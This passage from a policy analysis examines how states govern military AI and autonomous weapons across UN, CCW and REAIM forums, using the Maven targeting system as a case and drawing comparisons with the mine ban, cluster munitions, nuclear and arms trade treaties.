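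In December 2025 the full Assembly adopted the military AI resolution by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The opponents were Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The LAWS resolution passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The same five states and Belarus opposed it, and the abstainers included China, Poland and Türkiye.

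The majority for the LAWS resolution held in 2026, although the new text called on the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations", not merely to complete the elements of an instrument. The First Committee adopted it on 29 October by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, up from 156 votes in favour at the same stage a year earlier. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, names the opponents as Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The next day, 171 states supported the resolution on military AI, which provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), an article on the South Korean government's website.

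Three weeks after the LAWS vote, the CCW's parties could not even agree to use the word "negotiate". Treaty supporters had tried to put pressure on the others by raising the possibility of taking the talks elsewhere. Belgium warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would "significantly weaken stakeholders' confidence" in the convention. But moving the talks to the Assembly would threaten only a state that feared a treaty negotiated there, and a treaty does not bind states that decline to join.

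This record supports only part of Benvenisti and Downs's theory. Weaker states did manage to combine, across two resolutions and more than 160 governments. But the forum where they could outvote the great powers could not bind those powers, and in the GGE the same powers could block an agreement. The great powers did use their freedom to leave or stay away, but the United States and Russia mostly did so to avoid commitments rather than to find milder ones elsewhere.

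### Which texts cover Maven?

The choice of forum also matters because each forum covers different systems. For example, the Maven Smart System, supplied by the American company Palantir, analyses data and helps American forces identify targets. Klare reports that they used it in Iran during the American and Israeli airstrikes of February to April 2026.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) says that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Because the public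 evidence does not settle whether Maven contributed to the strike, the example can show which rules apply to such a system but not what would have prevented the strike.

| Process | Does it cover Maven? | Does the United States accept its texts? | Does anything bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGE on LAWS | No, if a person decides to attack | It takes part and can block them | No |
| REAIM | Yes | Those of 2023 and 2024, not 2026 | No |
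| Political Declaration | Yes | Yes, but it has suspended its work | No |
| Assembly, LAWS | No, if a person decides to attack | It voted against in 2025 and 2026 | No |
| Assembly, military AI | Yes | It voted for in 2024, against in 2025 | No |

The first obstacle is the definition of LAWS. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web. If so, Maven falls outside the GGE's draft characterisation. An officer who spent only ten seconds approving a suggested target would still count as a human operator intervening. At the June exchanges in Geneva, many participants worried that faster decisions leave less time for informed human judgement and so raise the risk of civilian deaths.

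Three of the five processes cover decision support, and the United States has accepted relevant commitments in two of them. In Seoul it endorsed the principle that responsibility can never pass to machines, and in the Political Declaration it said it would train personnel to guard against automation bias. If over-reliance on AI contributed to the Minab strike, this training commitment is the most relevant promise in any of these texts. But it is voluntary, and other endorsers have no procedure for enforcing it.

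The Assembly's process would be the natural place to raise such a case, because every UN member may take part. In June, participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to exclude AI from decisions to kill people. The United States did not attend, so it could not be asked about its use of Maven.

### Military exclusions in civilian AI rules

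Rules for civilian AI do not fill the gap, because their drafters left out military uses. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 binds companies and public bodies, but it exempts systems that they supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force, but states have not yet agreed on any specific international rules on the subject. The exemption ends if someone also uses the system for a civilian purpose, so the Act can apply to software in a police station but not to the same software in an army headquarters.

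The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, a binding treaty open to states outside Europe, likewise excludes matters of national defence.

The UN's newer civilian bodies have the same limit. The General Assembly confined both its scientific panel on AI and a companion forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to non-military matters. It later approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, over American objections (AP, 2026). The panel can therefore assess how often a language model makes mistakes in a hospital, but not how often the same model makes mistakes in choosing targets.

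### The law of armed conflict

Governments that see no need for new rules reply that the law of armed conflict already covers military AI. Commanders must distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and take feasible precautions, including checking that a target is military. These duties bind the United States when it uses Maven, whether or not it endorses another declaration. If outdated intelligence did lead to the Minab strike, the legal question would be whether the attackers did enough to verify the target, and they could not answer it by blaming the software.

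This reply is correct about whether the law applies, although not every state accepts even that. Iran told the First Committee in 2025 that it would be premature to call international law, including the law of armed conflict, fully applicable to AI. Egypt wanted the resolution to affirm that international law applies fully throughout a system's life. India accepted that the law of armed conflict governs such systems but, like the United States, rejected a role for human rights law.

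The existing law is much less specific about what a commander must do with a system like Maven. It requires feasible precautions but does not specify how recent the data must be, how many errors in testing are too many, or how long an officer should spend on each suggested target when the software produces hundreds a day. A state that wants to keep its freedom of action can see these gaps as useful flexibility, and Just Security notes that not all states are eager to see them filled.

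## Would one forum work better than several?

Tobias Vestner and Simon Cleobury of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, who wrote Just Security's July 2026 overview, make the fullest recent case for a single forum. They argue that overlapping talks cause confusion, scatter governments' efforts and slow their momentum, making a binding agreement less likely. They also warn of process fatigue, since the UN has recently run working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space, and states of all sizes already struggle to take part properly.

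A single forum would spare small foreign ministries some work, but it would not make delegations equal. In 2025 the GGE met for ten days, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. A small ministry that wanted to follow the whole subject also had to cover consultations in New York, REAIM's regional meetings and the First Committee. But even in September 2026, when everyone was negotiating one text in one place, smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the American and Russian lawyers.

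As a remedy, Vestner and Cleobury propose an open-ended working group, a UN body that every member state may join. It would examine a few specific aspects of how armed forces use AI and make recommendations. The other forums could continue, with the working group as their "center of gravity". They expect the current American government to stay away, and would proceed without it. In their view, a process is universal if every state can join it, even if some don't.

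### The June exchanges and the "structured dialogue"

States discussed this idea at the General Assembly's informal exchanges in June 2026, which Klare calls the first such gathering under UN auspices. The agenda from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), began with remarks by the sponsors, the Netherlands and South Korea. Companies, academics, campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross could take part alongside governments. Nobody had to negotiate a text, because the Assembly had asked only for what UNODA calls a "written factual summary" for the First Committee.

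Participants considered information exchanges, the targeting ban and the voluntary pledge, but reached no consensus on any of them. Many also insisted that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons.

Accounts differ on what states wanted next. Klare reports broad agreement that further consultations would be useful. Vestner and Cleobury go further, saying that most states wanted a new, universal UN process and that many saw a working group as the obvious choice. Several of those states wanted it to concentrate on narrow topics, such as the design of responsible systems or confidence-building measures (steps like sharing information so that rivals do not misread each other). Both accounts could be right, since states can more easily agree to keep meeting than agree on what the meetings should produce.

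South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that governments spend the following months working out a next step for the Assembly. That step is the "structured dialogue" in the October resolution. The name suggests something more regular than the June exchanges but less ambitious than a working group. Its importance will depend on whether participants may draft recommendations and whether a single objection can block them.

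The sponsors had reason to be cautious because the First Committee would vote a month before the CCW's parties decided the GGE's future. Vestner and Cleobury expected many states to wait for that decision before committing to a new process on military AI. They expected Austria to wait too before deciding whether to start separate talks on autonomous weapons in the Assembly.

The GGE's new mandate, which runs until 2028, settles for now where the talks on autonomous weapons will be held, but it prolongs the timing problem. Governments that held back in 2026 to avoid disturbing the GGE can give the same reason in 2027, and the CCW's parties normally meet after the First Committee has voted.

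### The general trade-off

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp examined the wider question in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), drawing on the history of other international regimes. They found that a central body tends to have more political weight and to spare its members duplicated work. But it can also be slow to change, and it has to choose between strict rules, which drive states away, and rules that everyone accepts, which tend to be shallow. Forum shopping can help or harm, since it lets states escape commitments but also lets them get round a blocked institution. The paper concludes that a well-designed central body could be better than fragmentation, but that being locked into a bad one could be worse.

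Military AI offers some support for their worry about lock-in. Negotiators in Seoul, for example, could revive the nuclear clause because they had a text separate from the Political Declaration. If every text on military AI had needed consensus in one body, Russia's objections in November 2026 could have stopped all of them. The objections weakened the GGE's mandate but did not change the REAIM texts or the Assembly's resolutions.

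Supporters of having several forums also say that ideas can move between them. HCSS, a think tank in The Hague that serves as the secretariat of REAIM's Global Commission, cites the Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI as an example of forums reinforcing each other. TRANSCEND's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications for International Peace* describes REAIM and the Political Declaration as "incubators for policy action". REAIM's founders did write the resolution, but it carried over REAIM's subject more than any specific limits.

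It is harder to show that one forum can speed up another's work. In 2025 the Assembly urged the GGE to complete its draft elements, and the GGE did so in September 2026, but its mandate was due to end that year anyway.

### Companies and the new UN centre

REAIM's most distinctive contribution has been bringing in the companies that build military AI. The June exchanges were also open to industry, so a UN process could involve these companies too, at least to some extent. Vestner and Cleobury suggest that REAIM's next summit, in Nairobi, should focus on giving governments in the global south better access to developers.

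UNIDIR is now working with companies too. On 17 June, the last day of the exchanges, it launched a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in Geneva. In October it announced a forum within the centre, planned voluntary guidelines for industry, and arranged consultations with defence firms, software developers, subcontractors and investors. Another project concerns the misuse of AI by armed groups. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, argued that companies' design decisions determine whether military systems are reliable and can operate within international law. But ABC News found him vague about what the forum would do.

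The centre adds another venue to a crowded field. Yet Geiss said that it had received money from all five major nuclear powers, including the United States, which has stayed away from the UN's intergovernmental talks. Governments probably find a research institute easier to support because it cannot adopt a text that embarrasses them. The centre can still give officials and engineers from rival countries a place to meet.

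### How the cyber talks merged

The UN has already merged competing talks on one military technology. From 2019 to 2021 it had two groups on cyber security, a small expert group that the United States proposed and an open-ended working group that Russia proposed. Both adopted reports by consensus in 2021, and states then continued the talks in a single working group.

That group's chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, told the First Committee that it had held eleven substantive sessions and adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025. A permanent body has replaced the group. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* describes the new body's first substantive plenary in July 2026, where delegates discussed threats, voluntary norms, international law, confidence-building and help for states with less expertise.

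The cyber talks show that fragmented talks can merge, and that a working group can keep the United States and Russia negotiating for years. But they have produced no new binding rules. They also had an advantage, because all the major powers had already accepted eleven voluntary norms in 2015. Military AI outside autonomous weapons has no comparable text that the United States, China and Russia all accept.

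### Leaving the CCW: mines and cluster munitions

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could also negotiate one among themselves outside the CCW, as governments have twice done for other weapons. At the CCW's review conference, nearly 100 countries backed talks on a binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

In May 1996 the CCW's parties restricted landmines further but did not ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States joined the final negotiations in Oslo and asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula and a long delay. The other governments refused. They did not need American agreement because the conference could adopt the treaty by a two-thirds vote. In December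 1997, 122 states signed. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined.

Norway did the same with cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. It began separate talks after the CCW's parties failed to agree on a treaty mandate in November 2006. In May 2008, 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin, but the largest military powers again stayed out.

The CCW's parties kept working on their own, weaker protocol. The 2011 draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones. The United States, Russia and China were willing to accept it. About fifty states, most of them supporters of the Dublin treaty, opposed it because it would have made it easier to legally justify weapons they had just banned. The talks then collapsed.

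This episode complicates the usual complaint about the consensus rule, because here supporters of the stronger rule used it to stop the great powers. A second forum also made compromise harder in the first. The supporters protected the ban from a competing standard, but they gave up a limited rule that would have retired many old weapons in American and Russian stocks.

Both treaties achieved a great deal among their members. Parties to the mine ban have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, before newer wars pushed the number up again. By the end of 2023, parties to the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed all their declared stocks, which contained about 179 million small bombs. The treaties also had some effect on countries that did not join. The United States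 hardly used anti-personnel mines for three decades, though it sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending it mines in 2024.

Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. It left the mine ban treaty that December, along with Estonia and Latvia, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined the mine ban and has mined Ukraine heavily. Ukraine declared in 2025 that it was suspending the mine ban, although the treaty does not provide for suspension and a state's withdrawal cannot take effect while it is at war.

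The mine ban treaty still has more than 160 members, but the five states that left were those with the most reason to expect an attack by a non-member. A treaty on autonomous weapons that Russia did not join would have the same weakness from the day it opened for signature. Poland, one of the five, already abstained on the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons.

### How far the comparison holds for software

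The drafters of the cluster munitions treaty could define the weapon by its construction. They exempted munitions containing fewer than ten small bombs if each bomb weighed more than four kilograms, was designed to detect and engage a single target, and could destroy and deactivate itself electronically. In 2008, the drafters treated a weapon's ability to find its own target as a safeguard because it made scattered explosions less likely, but a similar ability is the reason for concern in the GGE.

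Software makes such definitions less stable. An army might be able to switch a drone from requiring human approval to attacking automatically with an update or a change of settings, without altering the aircraft. An inspector could count the drones and still not know how many would attack without approval. The army also could not prove that it had given up the capability by destroying a stockpile, as it could with mines, because someone might have kept a copy of the code.

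Inspection is a smaller difference between landmines and military AI than it first appears, because the mine ban has no permanent inspectorate. It relies mainly on members' reports, which campaigners check. This has worked fairly well because mines leave evidence, and a deminer who finds one can often tell its type and origin. The wreckage of a drone, however, may not show whether a person approved its target, and the attacker usually holds the records that would. A treaty could require armies to keep such records, but outsiders would still need access to them.

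Armed forces also expect much more from AI than they did from anti-personnel mines, which many officers thought they could do without. Some governments that support a treaty may be less eager to sign one that bans weapons they plan to buy.

These difficulties are smaller for a treaty about how armies use weapons than for one about what they own. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and restricting the rest. A commander can obey a rule against using an autonomous weapon on people even if the same drone could lawfully attack a tank. The mine ban's approach is much harder to extend to decision-support software, which may be a general-purpose program with no weapon attached. Leaving the CCW would not help with that software anyway, since the GGE's mandate does not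 cover it.

### Consensus or a vote?

Anyone designing a new forum has to choose a decision rule, and earlier UN talks give some idea of the consequences.

| Talks | Decision rule | Nuclear-armed powers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber working group, 2021–2025 | Consensus | Took part | Voluntary norms and a permanent forum |
| Nuclear disarmament, 2016–2017 | Vote | Stayed away | A binding ban with no nuclear-armed members |
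| Arms Trade Treaty, 2012–2013 | Consensus, then a vote | Took part | A binding treaty; China later joined, Russia did not |

Vestner and Cleobury suggest that a consensus rule might make the United States and Russia more willing to join a working group on military AI, since each could block whatever it disliked. They do not say which rule the sponsors should choose. The suggestion is plausible for Russia, which has asked for consensus, but less convincing for the United States, which would not let even the consensus-based Disarmament Commission take up the subject.

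An open-ended working group can also vote. One on nuclear disarmament did so in August 2016, when 68 states supported a report recommending negotiations on a ban and 22 opposed it. The following July, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It binds its members to far stricter rules than the nuclear powers would have accepted, but those powers have kept their arsenals. A majority could produce a similar treaty on military AI, which might strengthen the stigma against some uses but would place no legal duty on the armies that use AI most.

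States used both rules for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. They negotiated it by consensus until Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text in March 2013. The treaty's supporters then took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. The major exporters had already shaped the text into one they could accept, and the vote prevented three governments from blocking it. The United States signed the treaty that year but never ratified it, and President Trump renounced the signature in 2019.

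Sponsors of a process on military AI could try the same sequence, but Russia and the United States know the precedent. If the sponsors keep the option of a later vote, Russia may decide that it has not been offered consensus at all. If they rule out a vote, the other governments will have to start again in another forum to adopt a text that Russia or the United States rejects.
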